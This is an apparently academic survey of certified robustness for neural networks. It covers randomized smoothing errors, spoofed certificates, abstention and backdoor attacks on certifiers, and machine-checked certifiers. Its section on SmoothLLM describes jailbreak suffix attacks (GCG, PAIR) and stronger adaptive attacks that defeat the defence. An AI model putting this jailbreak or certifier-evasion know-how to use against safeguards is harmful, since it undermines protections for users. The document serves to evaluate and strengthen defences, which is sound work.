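Cohen and colleagues' prediction algorithm prevents most of these wrong answers by abstaining unless the leading class is clearly ahead. With 100 votes split between two classes at α = 0.001, the leader needs at least 67. On unaltered ImageNet images, the algorithm abstained 12% of the time with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. At the attacked point, where the leading class has a 52% share, it would abstain on more than 99% of calls with 100 samples, so the attacker could almost always prevent a correct answer, even though it would be hard to cause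 a wrong one.

The proof also shows how far from x the deployed system will still answer. At distance d, A's share is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

To answer at least 99% of the time with 100 samples, the system must assign about 77% of noisy copies of the input to the top class. If that share is p = 0.9 at the original input and the noise level is σ = 0.5, it is guaranteed to stay at 0.77 or above only within a distance of 0.27, while the certified radius is 0.64. An evaluation should therefore state how many samples were used for prediction and for certification, and whether the deployed system abstains.

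### Noise that doesn't match the formula

The formula assumes Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. A programmer who wants σ = 0.5 but passes the variance, 0.25, to a function that expects the standard deviation gets half the intended noise. The images are then easier for the base classifier to label and the vote shares rise, but the program still multiplies by 0.5, so every radius is twice as large as the theorem supports. Adding the noise after normalisation causes a similar error. The standard deviations of CIFAR-10's colour channels are about 0.2, so noise of 0.5 on normalised values is only about 0.1 on the original pixel scale. Cohen and colleagues add the noise before normalising.

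The random number generator can also be at fault. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) altered the default generator of NumPy, a common numerical library, and certified 500 CIFAR-10 images with 10,000 samples each at σ = 0.25. They compared the new radii with the original ones and ran two kinds of test on the generator. The frequency test, from a set published by the US standards agency NIST, checks that zeros and ones are equally common, and a good generator should pass at least 980 of 1,000 runs. The Shapiro–Wilk test checks whether the noise is Gaussian, and a p-value below 0.01 counts as a failure.

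| Change to the generator | Radius more than 1.5 times too large | Largest increase | Frequency tests passed | Shapiro–Wilk p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All negative noise made positive | 28% of images | 81 times | 0 of 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Some negative noise made positive | 9% | 18 times | 299 of 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Some noise moved towards zero | 7% | 6 times | 309 of 1,000 | 0.045 |

The radius that grew 81 times must have started below 0.01, because no radius can exceed 0.8 with these settings. The increase also came from the crudest of the three changes, which would be obvious from a plot because the noise was never negative. The last row is more worrying because a few radii are badly wrong even though the noise passes the Shapiro–Wilk test on 5,000 samples.

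The NIST frequency test detects all three changes in the table, but only because Dahiya and colleagues ran it on a million bits at a time. NIST's recommended minimum for this test is 100 bits, and the two subtler changes became detectable only above about 100,000 bits. Dahiya and colleagues recommend testing the Gaussian noise itself with several different tests and about 100,000 samples, since no single test reliably caught every change. It also helps to certify some of the images again with a different random number generator on another machine. The vote counts should agree to within ordinary sampling error.

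### Rounding errors in the votes

The rounding errors in other certificates mostly matter at the very edge of the radius. In randomised smoothing, they can make a certificate false well inside it. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, demonstrate this with a classifier for a single pixel x. It returns 1 if

(x − a) + a = x

on the computer, and 0 otherwise, with a = 210/255. In exact arithmetic the answer would always be 1. In floating-point arithmetic, it depends on the last digits of x.

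When the certifier adds noise to the pixel value a, the computer rounds the sum, and the rounded sums pass the test almost every time. Adding noise to a pixel value of 0 requires no rounding, and only 46% of the results pass. The smoothed classifier therefore returns 1 at a and 0 at zero, which is 0.82 away. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, the usual algorithm wrongly certifies a radius of 1.9 around a, and a looser confidence bound still certifies 1.26.

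The theorem relies on noisy copies of two nearby images being hard to tell apart, but rounding leaves traces that reveal which image a copy came from. A classifier can combine the traces from thousands of pixels. Voráček and Hein built such a classifier for a two-class version of CIFAR-10. Its certified accuracy was 100% at radius 3 on 1,000 test images, although every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a dishonest company could combine such a classifier with an ordinary network to pass an official robustness test on known images.

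The remedy samples the rounded noisy pixel values directly instead of adding noise to an image. Pixels take only 256 values, so the program can calculate the probability of each rounded noisy value in advance, to any precision it needs, and then use random integers to choose among them. For the single-pixel example, the new procedure correctly certifies a radius of only 0.6. It remains valid for ordinary networks because rounding the noisy image counts as part of the base classifier, and the theorem allows any base classifier.

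On the adversarially trained networks that Voráček and Hein tested, certified accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images never differed by more than 0.4 percentage points between the old and new procedures. The old procedure took 9.82 seconds per image. The new one took 9.87 seconds if it reused one set of noise for all images and 31.7 seconds if it drew new noise for each. Reusing the noise keeps each certificate valid at level α, but the failures are no longer independent. One unlucky set could make many certificates wrong at once, and the correction to certified accuracy given above doesn't apply because it assumes independence.

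Voráček and Hein also point out that each vote must be independent of earlier inputs and answers. Their extreme example of a violation is a classifier that returns 0 for its first million calls and 1 after that. A much more likely violation is batch normalisation left in training mode, which makes each noisy copy's answer depend on the other copies in its batch.

### Attacking a smoothed classifier

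An attack on a smoothed classifier has to change the result of the whole vote. Cohen and colleagues adapted PGD by averaging the gradient of the loss over 1,000 noisy copies at each of 20 steps:

g = Σᵢ ∇L(x + δ + εᵢ, y),

where δ is the change so far and the εᵢ are fresh noise. Each step moves δ a distance of 0.1 along g. They acknowledge that a high average loss isn't quite the right goal. A few copies with a very high loss can raise the average without changing many votes, and the attacker needs another class to overtake the original one.

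Randomness in a defence makes attacks on it hard to debug, because two runs of the same code can give different results. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) removes this problem by fixing the random seed before every prediction. Under PGD, the classifier was equally accurate with fixed and random noise once it used about five noisy copies of each input. Its robustness therefore comes from averaging over nearby points, not the randomness. An evaluator can safely search for adversarial examples with fixed noise but needs fresh noise to confirm them.

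One changed answer, or one vote that A loses, doesn't refute a certificate. To confirm a violation at a candidate point x′, the evaluator should do the following:

1. Stop the search and check that x′ lies within the certified radius R.
2. Classify 100,000 noisy copies of x′ with noise that the search never used.
3. Compute an upper confidence bound on A's vote share. If it is below 1/2, the theorem's guarantee has failed at x′.

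At 99.9% confidence, A must receive about 49,500 votes or fewer. A count of 49,800 is not low enough, even though A has lost the majority of the sampled votes. If an evaluator tests 1,000 candidates this way, about one may fail by chance, so the confidence level has to rise with the number of candidates.

A may still win with less than half the votes if the rest are spread over several classes, so the evaluator also has to show that another class is ahead of A. The evaluator should certify x again with fresh noise, because even correct code fails on up to 0.1% of images. If the new radius also includes x′, chance is an unlikely explanation. The evaluator should also count the violations, since correct code would produce 20 or more among 10,000 certificates less than 0.4% of the time.

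The vote shares can reveal an error even if the attack never changes the answer. If p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 1.16, and A's share at a distance of 0.5 should be at least 0.91. If the code mistakenly used σ = 0.25, A's share at that distance would be only 0.63 for a flat decision boundary. A would still win, but the gap between 0.63 and 0.91 is far too large to be chance.

### What attacks have found

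Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier beyond its certified radii, and Dahiya and colleagues report that the attack succeeded 17% of the time at 1.5 times the radius and 53% at twice the radius. These successes don't violate any certificates, but they show that the attack works, which makes any failure of the attack inside the radius more informative. The 53% rate also means that for about half of the images, the certified radius is at least half of the true robust radius.

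Maho and colleagues got a very different result with black-box attacks, which use only the classifier's final answers. They attacked smoothed versions of an ImageNet network on 200 images, with up to 2,000 queries per image, and needed changes at least 30 times as large as the certified radii to fool them. The networks and noise levels differ from those of Cohen and colleagues, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that the black-box attacks missed many adversarial examples with much smaller changes.

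Maho and colleagues also found that classifiers resisted these attacks better when they used fewer noisy copies of each image. The attacks look for the decision boundary by repeatedly halving the distance between two images that the classifier labels differently, and an unreliable label sends the search the wrong way. They conclude that using few samples is a better defence in practice. But the benefit probably depends on the attacker being able to make only a few queries, since an attacker who can repeat each query can average out the randomness. Using few samples also conflicts with certification, which needs many samples to prove a large radius.

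Certificates can help an attacker. Dahiya and colleagues describe a 2023 attack by Cullen and others that searched only outside the certified radius and succeeded more often than the best previous attacks. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. An evaluator can use the same method to measure attack accuracy beyond the certified radius, but not to look for violations, because those can occur only inside it.

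## Testing attacks the certificate does not cover

An attack doesn't break a certified defence if it succeeds only outside the certified radius or makes a kind of change that the threat model excludes. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to withstand any change with an ℓ2 size of up to 1.5. Only an adversarial example within that limit can refute the claim. One that exceeds it but meets a different limit, such as an ℓ∞ size below 0.1, is not a break. Carlini and colleagues still consider finding such examples important research, because they can show that the defence is of limited use in practice.

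An evaluation can therefore include such attacks to show how useful a true certificate is to a user, as long as it reports them separately from the search for violations.

### Certificates in one norm, attacks in another

Suppose that a CIFAR-10 image has a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.5, but the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget and may change every value by up to c. Changing all d values of an image by c produces a change with an ℓ2 size of c√d. The certificate covers every such attack only if c√d is at most 0.5. With d = 3,072, this means

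c ≤ 0.5 / √3072 ≈ 0.0090 ≈ 2.3/255.

The common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is about three and a half times as large. Cullen and colleagues give the general rule for converting between norms in their 2025 position paper. The more values an image has, the less an ℓ2 certificate guarantees against an ℓ∞ attacker.

| Dataset | Values per image | ℓ∞ budget covered by an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 | ℓ2 size of a change of 8/255 to every value |
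|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 4.6/255 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 2.3/255 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 0.3/255 | 12.2 |

On ImageNet, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 doesn't cover a change of one brightness step (1/255) to every pixel value. Covering a change of 8/255 to every value would take a radius of 12.2, but smoothing with σ = 1 and 100,000 samples can't certify more than about 3.8.

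These conversions give the worst case. The CIFAR-10 certificate covers changes of 8/255 to any 254 of the 3,072 values, and the classifier may also resist many changes that the certificate doesn't cover. An ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 would show how often it fails to resist them.

An ℓ∞ certificate guarantees little against an ℓ2 attacker, who can concentrate the whole perturbation on a single input value. A certificate for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 covers every ℓ2 perturbation only up to size 8/255, or about 0.03, while an attacker allowed an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.5 can shift one value by half its range.

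Some changes are large in both norms but hard to notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel, for example, can change most of its pixel values. Cullen and colleagues point out that norm-based certificates are unlikely to cover shifts and rotations.

### Certificates for wrong answers

Certified accuracy leaves out certificates for wrong answers, which is possible because the test images are labelled. A system that runs the certifier on each new input has no labels, so it can't separate certificates for wrong answers from certificates for right ones.

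An attacker can therefore aim for an altered image that the model both misclassifies and certifies. If the certifier is sound, this takes a fairly large change. Let R be the certified radius of the original image x, and R′ the radius of the altered image x′. The model gives one answer everywhere in the first ball and a different answer everywhere in the second, so the balls can't overlap and

‖x′ − x‖ > R + R′.

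If the certified radius is 0.4 for the original input and 1.2 for the misclassified one, the change between them must be larger than 1.6. If an evaluator finds a smaller change, at least one of the two certificates is false.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) showed in *Breaking certified defenses* that changes of this size can still look natural. Their Shadow Attack penalises features that people notice, such as abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels and shifts in colour, instead of limiting the norm of the change. Against a smoothed classifier, it searches for an altered image whose noisy copies are consistently assigned to the same wrong class, because this consistency produces a large certified radius. The table shows the average certified radii.

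| Dataset | σ | Natural images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the altered images have larger certified radii on average, but this isn't true for ImageNet at the two higher noise levels. They tried only ten wrong classes on ImageNet to save computation, so trying more classes might have produced larger radii.

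They also attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP, whose certificates cover an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. On average, the nine smaller networks gave certified right answers for 27.9% of the natural images and certified wrong answers for 33.1% of the altered ones. A system therefore can't detect altered images just by rejecting inputs with small radii or no certificate. Cullen and colleagues suggest that altered inputs may tend to have smaller radii, but concede that no theory supports this.

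The Shadow Attack's changes are large, with an ℓ2 size of about 13 in two ImageNet examples. *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, AAAI 2026) introduced GhostCert, an attack that achieves the same effect with smaller changes, confined to the parts of the image that matter most to the classifier. For one photograph with an original radius of 0.40, the Shadow Attack obtained a radius of 1.14 for the wrong answer with a change of size 13.28, while GhostCert obtained 1.23 with a change of size 4. A change of size 4 spread evenly over an ImageNet image is only 2.6 brightness steps per value, which helps explain why such changes can be hard to see.

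Vo and colleagues attacked 100 correctly classified ImageNet images for each model and noise level, with ℓ2 budgets from 2 to 10. Against an ensemble of three smoothed networks at σ = 0.25, GhostCert caused a wrong answer on nearly every image, while the Shadow Attack levelled off at about 40%. When the attacker had to obtain a certificate for one chosen wrong class, GhostCert's success rate was over 80% and the Shadow Attack's was just over 20%. The most resistant defence was DensePure, which uses a diffusion model to denoise each copy before classifying it, but GhostCert still fooled it on 30% to 100% of the images, depending on the settings.

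In a user study, people judged GhostCert's images more natural than the Shadow Attack's in 58% to 74% of comparisons. The study didn't compare them with the original photographs, so it doesn't show whether people would notice the changes. Vo and colleagues stress that the certificates remain correct.

Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, looked for the smallest change to an image that produces a wrong answer with a certificate of any size. Their attack doesn't search inside the ball covered by the original image's certificate. Once it finds a wrong answer, it uses the altered image's certificate to calculate how far it can move back towards the original while keeping that answer. It found the smallest adversarial examples 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%, but on ImageNet it succeeded on notably fewer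 images than PGD.

Following the recommendation to keep certificates and vote shares confidential can help only against attackers who don't have the model, because anyone who has it can run the certifier. The 2019 guidance by Carlini and colleagues tells evaluators to assume that attackers know how the defence works, so an evaluation shouldn't count on this secrecy.

### Forcing a system to abstain

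If a system answers only when it has a certificate, attackers can also try to stop it from answering, and that may be enough for their purposes.

High certified accuracy doesn't rule out attacks that force a system to abstain. If an input has a certified radius of R, an attacker who moves it by ε leaves a guaranteed radius of only R − ε. A system that requires a certified radius of at least ε before it answers is therefore guaranteed to answer only if R was at least 2ε, even with a perfect certifier. For smoothed classifiers trained with CAT-RS, Sun and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 50.5% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 38.5% at 1.0. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can't change the answer on any of the inputs in the 50.5%, but might force the system to abstain on nearly a quarter of them.

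Vo and colleagues attacked a single smoothed network and recorded how often it abstained. At σ = 0.5 and an ℓ2 budget of 2, it abstained on 84% of the altered images, compared with 8% at each of the other two noise levels, so the risk of abstention depends heavily on the settings.

An attacker who can influence training can plant a trigger that makes the certifier fail. In *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) trained MNIST networks with such a trigger, a small white square in the corner of the image. The networks still classified 98.6% of the marked images correctly on average. But at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, the certifier verified 94.1% of the ordinary images and none of the marked ones. Ordinary test images don't contain the square, so certified accuracy measured on them doesn't reveal the backdoor.

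An attacker can make a certifier reject many marked inputs by adding a few images to the training data. Lorenz and colleagues added marked traffic signs with random labels, equal to 1% of the training set. After certified training, the certifier approved 73.5% of ordinary signs at a perturbation budget of 0.01, the same as before the attack, but only 32.2% of marked signs.

The same method had a different effect on an MNIST network with certified training at a budget of 0.05. The certifier still approved 93.6% of the marked images, but the five networks in that group classified an average of 8.8% of marked images correctly. Even if the other four misclassified every marked image, this one classified at most 44% correctly, so more than half of its certificates were for wrong answers.

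The cost of abstention depends on the fallback, which may be a simpler model, a slower certifier or a person. Lorenz and colleagues describe the cost with two formulas, in which a is the share of inputs on which the model abstains:

average usefulness = (1 − a) · u_model + a · u_fallback
average cost = c_model + a · c_fallback.

Suppose the main model is right 95% of the time, and a simpler fallback, used when the main model abstains, is right 70% of the time. If an attack raises the abstention rate from 2% to 80%, overall accuracy falls from 94.5% to 75%.

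A human fallback may keep accuracy high, but Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person takes about 1,000 times as long as a model. With 100,000 inputs a day and five seconds per review, the work comes to 2.8 hours a day at an abstention rate of 2% and 111 hours at 80%. They give the example of an app store that sends uncertified apps to human reviewers. An attacker who hid a trigger in a widely used software library could overwhelm the reviewers and hold up everyone's updates.

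Evaluators can test for ordinary abstention attacks by changing the attack's goal from causing a wrong answer to preventing certification. They should then report the abstention rate under attack and the resources the fallback uses. This test is unlikely to find a hidden trigger. Lorenz and colleagues tried three existing backdoor defences. Two detected nothing, and the third, which removes inactive units from the network, raised the certified share of images with the trigger only from 15.6% to 38.0%.

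### Language-model guarantees that rest on an assumption

The certificates so far hold for every attack within the threat model. The guarantee for SmoothLLM, a defence for language models, also depends on how the attack behaves. Robey, Wong and colleagues (*SmoothLLM*, 2023) designed it to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that lead a model to produce content it would normally refuse. Many jailbreaks add a suffix of odd-looking characters to a harmful request. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and runs the model on all of them. A judge program labels each response as harmful or harmless, and SmoothLLM returns one from the majority group.

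The guarantee assumes that the suffix is "k-unstable", which means that the jailbreak fails whenever at least k of the suffix's characters change. Robey and colleagues use this to calculate α, the probability that one copy gets a harmless response. With N copies, the defence succeeds with probability

Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over all t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

The paper calls the assumption a simplification and supports it with results for GCG, an attack that automatically searches for suffixes. GCG succeeded on 98% of prompts for the language model Vicuna and 51% for Llama 2. Some ways of changing 10% of the characters in each suffix reduced the success rate to below 1%.

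These suffixes are clearly fragile, but SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes they are k-unstable, meaning that every suffix that differs from them in at least k places fails. If an attacker finds two working suffixes for the same request that differ in k or more places, neither is k-unstable. The guarantee also doesn't cover PAIR, an attack that rewrites the request in ordinary language. SmoothLLM only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4.

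Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna. They found that the attack's success rate declined gradually as more characters changed, without reaching zero. For random character swaps on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

success rate = 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

which stays above 1.3% however many characters change. They propose a weaker assumption, in which a jailbreak survives k or more changes with a probability of at most s. (They write ε for this probability, but it has nothing to do with a perturbation budget.)

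In one example, a 240-character prompt includes a 100-character suffix, and SmoothLLM changes 24 characters in each copy. The example sets k to 6 and s to 5%. At least six of the changes fall in the suffix about 98% of the time, so α is at least 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.93. With ten copies, the defence then succeeds more than 99.9% of the time.

If another attack found suffixes that survive 60% of the time, α could be as low as 0.39, and the formula would guarantee the defence a success rate of only 34%. Voting makes the more common outcome more likely, so using more copies would then weaken the guarantee.

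An average survival rate can also hide dangerous suffixes. The formula uses a value of s for each suffix, but the fitted curve combines results from many prompts. Suppose 95% of suffixes never survive the changes and 5% always do. The average is 5%, but voting gives no protection against the suffixes that always survive, so the defence would succeed 95% of the time, not 99.9%. Attackers could then keep using the suffixes that work.

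Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that their curve may not apply to other attacks or models. They tested only models with seven billion parameters, and they assume that attackers don't adapt to the random changes.

SmoothLLM did much worse against a later, stronger attack. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) improved the search for suffixes and tested it on 50 harmful requests. Three models protected by SmoothLLM refused 62% to 68% of the requests, whereas Robey and colleagues had reported that GCG succeeded less than 1% of the time. Some of the remaining 32% to 38% may not be real jailbreaks. Robey and colleagues found that a model sometimes replies that a garbled prompt makes no sense, and several common judges count that reply as a jailbreak.

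Chen and colleagues nevertheless think 62% to 68% overestimates the true robustness, because randomness makes better suffixes harder to find. The same attack reduced the refusal rate to 0–2% for every defence they tested that didn't use randomness.

They also prove lower bounds that don't assume fragile suffixes, for a safety detector that decides whether a prompt is harmful. The method randomly replaces tokens (words and word fragments) and calculates how many an attacker could change without altering the smoothed detector's verdict. The average was 2.02 tokens for a detector based on GPT-4o. For one based on Llama 3, it was 6.41 tokens when the attacker could change only a suffix. The attacks on SmoothLLM used 20-token suffixes, so these guarantees cover far fewer changes than a practical attacker can make. They also cover only the detector's verdict, not a chatbot's reply.

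A single suffix that still works after k changes refutes the k-unstable assumption. Attack data can also be used to estimate the survival rate for a particular attack and model, but not to set an upper limit for untried attacks, and attackers who know about SmoothLLM have good reason to look for suffixes that survive. Robey and colleagues tried to find such suffixes by attacking a simplified version of SmoothLLM, but the ones they found were no stronger than ordinary suffixes. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that one failed attempt is weak evidence. Anyone who relies on an estimated survival rate has to measure it again when better attacks appear, so the guarantee doesn't end the cycle of attack and repair.

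### Whether certification gives security

In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues argue that today's certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". They point out that an ℓ2 radius of 2 means little to users who don't know how far apart the images in their own data are. They also compare certification to privacy research, where a formal guarantee can turn into advertising. In their view, the only reliable information a user can act on is that an input has no certificate.

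Mangal and colleagues had defended certification two years earlier, calling robustness to norm-bounded changes a minimal requirement for using models safely where security is critical. They accept that this threat model makes attackers too weak by limiting them to small changes, and too strong by giving them full control over the input. But they argue that nobody can formally define which images look alike to a person, and that robustness in a norm is the foundation for other kinds of robustness. Similarly, Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that a model that fails against norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings.

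These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a requirement can be necessary without being sufficient. Cullen and colleagues agree that an attacker who stays within the certified radius can't change the answer. They doubt that users can know whether an attacker will stay within it, and the spoofed certificates on ImageNet support that doubt.

They answer the objection that even partial protection is an improvement by arguing that overconfident users will drop other protections. This is plausible, but they cite no study of people who use certified models, so the size of the effect is unknown.

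Their advice to act on missing certificates has problems too. At 8/255, the CROWN-IBP networks that Ghiasi and colleagues attacked gave no certified correct answer for about 72% of natural images. Many unaltered images would therefore raise an alarm, and an attacker could use an abstention attack to raise as many more alarms as they wanted.

The minimum-requirement argument applies only if attackers can make the changes the certificate covers. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels by a large amount, but can't adjust every pixel in the camera's image by 2/255. An ℓ∞ certificate for 2/255 doesn't protect against the sticker, and a network without a certificate might still read the sign correctly.

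## Proving the certifying code correct

Attacks can expose a faulty certifier, but they can't show that a certifier is sound, because a bug may affect only inputs that nobody has tried. A machine-checked proof can cover every input. Researchers have pursued such proofs in two ways, by proving once that the certifier's code is correct and by having a verifier write out a proof of each answer, which a small separate program then checks.

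### A certifier written in Dafny

Tobler and colleagues took the first route, and found the flaws in GloRo's code along the way. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* describes their certifier, which they wrote in Dafny, a language that lets programmers state what each piece of code must achieve. An automatic prover then checks that the code achieves it for every possible input, and Dafny reports an error if the proof fails.

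Like GloRo, the program uses a Lipschitz bound L_ij for each pair of classes i and j, which it computes once per network. If class j has the highest score y_j, the program issues a certificate when

y_j − y_i > ε · L_ij for every other class i.

For this step, Dafny proves the statement that if the code returns "true", no change to the input of size ε or less alters the network's answer. The statement covers every network for which the bounds hold and every input that produces these scores. When two classes tie for the highest score, the left-hand side is zero for one of them, so the code does not certify the answer. If Tobler and colleagues had repeated GloRo's mistake with ties, Dafny could not have proved the statement, because it would have been false.

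The bounds L_ij need an operator norm for every layer before the last, and the proof requires a value that is never too small.

### Approaching a norm from below or above

GloRo's power iteration can't provide such a value. Its estimate ‖Mv‖/‖v‖ measures how much the matrix M stretches a single vector v, so it can't exceed the operator norm, which is the most that M stretches any vector.

Tobler and colleagues used Gram iteration instead, a method from earlier work that approaches the norm from above. It starts with M₀ = M and repeats

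M_{k+1} = M_kᵀ M_k.

After n steps, the method computes the Frobenius norm of M_n, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and then takes the square root n times. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the operator norm, so it gives an upper bound. Each step squares the operator norm, so the n square roots return the bound to the scale of M. The steps also make the largest stretch dominate the smaller ones, which brings the bound closer to the operator norm of M.

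The matrix M with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) has operator norm (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.61803. Power iteration multiplies repeatedly by MᵀM, which has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), so it moves from v = (1, 0) to (1, 1), then (2, 3), then (5, 8). At (1, 1), Mv is (2, 1), so the estimate is √5/√2, or about 1.58114, which is below the operator norm. Gram iteration starts with the Frobenius norm of M, which is √3. After one step, it takes the square root of the Frobenius norm of MᵀM. That norm is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 4) = √7, so the estimate is about 1.62658, which is above the operator norm.

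| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00000 | 1.73205 |
| 1 | 1.58114 | 1.62658 |
| 2 | 1.61722 | 1.61813 |
| 3 | 1.61802 | 1.61803 |

Power iteration and Gram iteration both converge quickly to the spectral norm, but stopping power iteration early can make the certified radius too large. Suppose an input has a margin of 1 and the margin's Lipschitz constant is a spectral norm of 1.61803. The correct certified radius is 1/1.61803, or 0.618. After one step, power iteration gives 0.632, which is too large, while Gram iteration gives 0.615, which is safe.

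Power iteration can also fail to converge to the correct value. If it starts at exactly (1.618…, −1), which is perpendicular to the direction M stretches most, its estimate in exact arithmetic is 0.618 at every step. A random start makes this extremely unlikely, but a proof that covers every run has to allow for it.

Running too few steps of Gram iteration only makes the bound loose. In exact arithmetic, the bound for a 128-unit layer after n steps is at most 128^(1/2ⁿ⁺¹) times the layer's true norm. For eight such layers, the product of the bounds could be 83% too large after five steps, but less than 1% too large after 11.

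The Dafny program calculates with exact fractions, and every multiplication roughly doubles the number of digits in them. To keep the numbers manageable, it rescales the matrix at each step, cuts every entry to 16 decimal places and adds an upper limit on the resulting error to the bound. Its square roots must also never be too small, so it computes them with Heron's method, which replaces a guess r for √x with the average of r and x/r. This average is never below √x. For x = 2, starting from 2, the guesses are 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.41422, all above the true root.

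### Results and running time

Tobler and colleagues ran 11 Gram steps for the MNIST network, which has eight hidden layers of 128 units. This took 17 minutes on a laptop. The verified program then certified 95.74% of the 10,000 test outputs at an ℓ2 budget of 0.3. GloRo's unverified code certified 95.76%, or two more outputs. Both figures include certificates for wrong answers.

On CIFAR-10, where certified accuracy was 0.22 percentage points below GloRo's figure, computing the bounds took 19 hours. Most of the extra time comes from the larger images. After one Gram step, the first layer's matrix has as many rows and columns as the image has numbers, 3,072 for CIFAR-10 and 784 for MNIST. The work of multiplying such matrices grows with the cube of their size, so CIFAR-10 needs about (3,072/784)³ ≈ 60 times as much, which would turn MNIST's 17 minutes into 17 hours.

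Multiplying in a different order should avoid most of this work. The first layer has only 512 units, and a matrix has the same operator norm as its transpose, so Gram iteration could start from the transpose and work with 512 rows and columns instead of 3,072. The proof would then also need to show that the two norms are equal.

Restricting the program to simple networks lowers certified accuracy far more than replacing GloRo's code with verified code does. Tobler and colleagues cite an unverified certified accuracy of 78.1% for the best CIFAR-10 networks of this kind at the same budget, more than twice their own 35.95%. Their CIFAR-10 network classified only 57.7% of unchanged images correctly. On MNIST, the corresponding gap in certified accuracy was just 0.3 points.

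### What the Dafny proof leaves out

The program handles only fully connected layers with ReLU units, so it can't certify convolutional networks. It also excludes biases, the constants that most layers add to their outputs. Biases should be easy to include, because adding the same constant to two outputs doesn't change the distance between them or the Lipschitz bounds.

Dafny also takes three mathematical facts as axioms, without proof:

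- the operator norm of MᵀM is the square of the operator norm of M;
- the Frobenius norm is at least as large as the operator norm;
- the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths.

All three are textbook results, so the main risk is a mistake in writing them down. A false axiom could let Dafny prove a false statement about the certifier. Users also have to trust Dafny's prover and compiler, and the code that reads the network's weights from a file.

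The proof models the network in exact arithmetic, so it doesn't cover rounding when the network runs. It also doesn't rule out that a user has entered the perturbation budget in the wrong units.

### A proof for every answer

Proving the code of a complete verifier correct would be much harder than doing so for a Lipschitz certifier, because complete verifiers are large programs optimised for speed. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes a way around this problem called proof production, in which the verifier writes out a proof of each answer, so only the program that checks the proofs has to be correct.

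When a verifier finds an adversarial example, anyone can check it by running the network on that example. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) extends the verifier Marabou to also provide evidence when it reports that no adversarial example exists. Marabou describes an attack as a set of equations and limits on the network's values. If it can't show directly that these contradict one another, it picks a ReLU and considers two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. It keeps splitting cases until each one ends in a contradiction, and the proof is the resulting tree of cases.

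Their example is a network with two ReLU units in a row:

b₁ = x₁ − x₂, f₁ = ReLU(b₁), b₂ = −2f₁, f₂ = ReLU(b₂), y = f₂.

Suppose x₁ lies between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1. The question is whether y can lie between 0.25 and 0.5. The proof has three cases.

1. The first unit is off, so b₁ is at most 0. But x₁ − x₂ is at least 2 − 1 = 1.
2. The first unit is on and the second is off, so y is 0. But y has to be at least 0.25.
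3. Both units are on, so f₁ = b₁ and b₂ is at least 0.

For the third case, Marabou supplies a list of multipliers, one for each equation. Moving everything in each equation to one side and using the multipliers −2, 1 and −2 gives

−2(x₁ − x₂ − b₁) + 1(−b₂ − 2f₁) − 2(b₁ − f₁) = −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂.

Every bracket is zero, so this sum must be zero. But its largest possible value is −2 × 2 + 2 × 1 − 0 = −2, so the third case is impossible too. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever linear equations and limits contradict one another.

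The checker confirms that the tree starts from the original verification query, that each split covers both states of the unit, and that the multipliers in each final case produce a contradiction. It also checks any intermediate bounds against a fixed list of rules. None of these checks depend on how Marabou found the multipliers, so if a bug or rounding error in its search leads to a false answer, a correct checker will reject the proof.

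### Cost and reach of proof production

Isac and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu, 45 small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Marabou proved 113 of 180 properties, and recording the proofs added an average of 5.7% to its running time. Checking a proof was usually considerably faster than finding the original answer.

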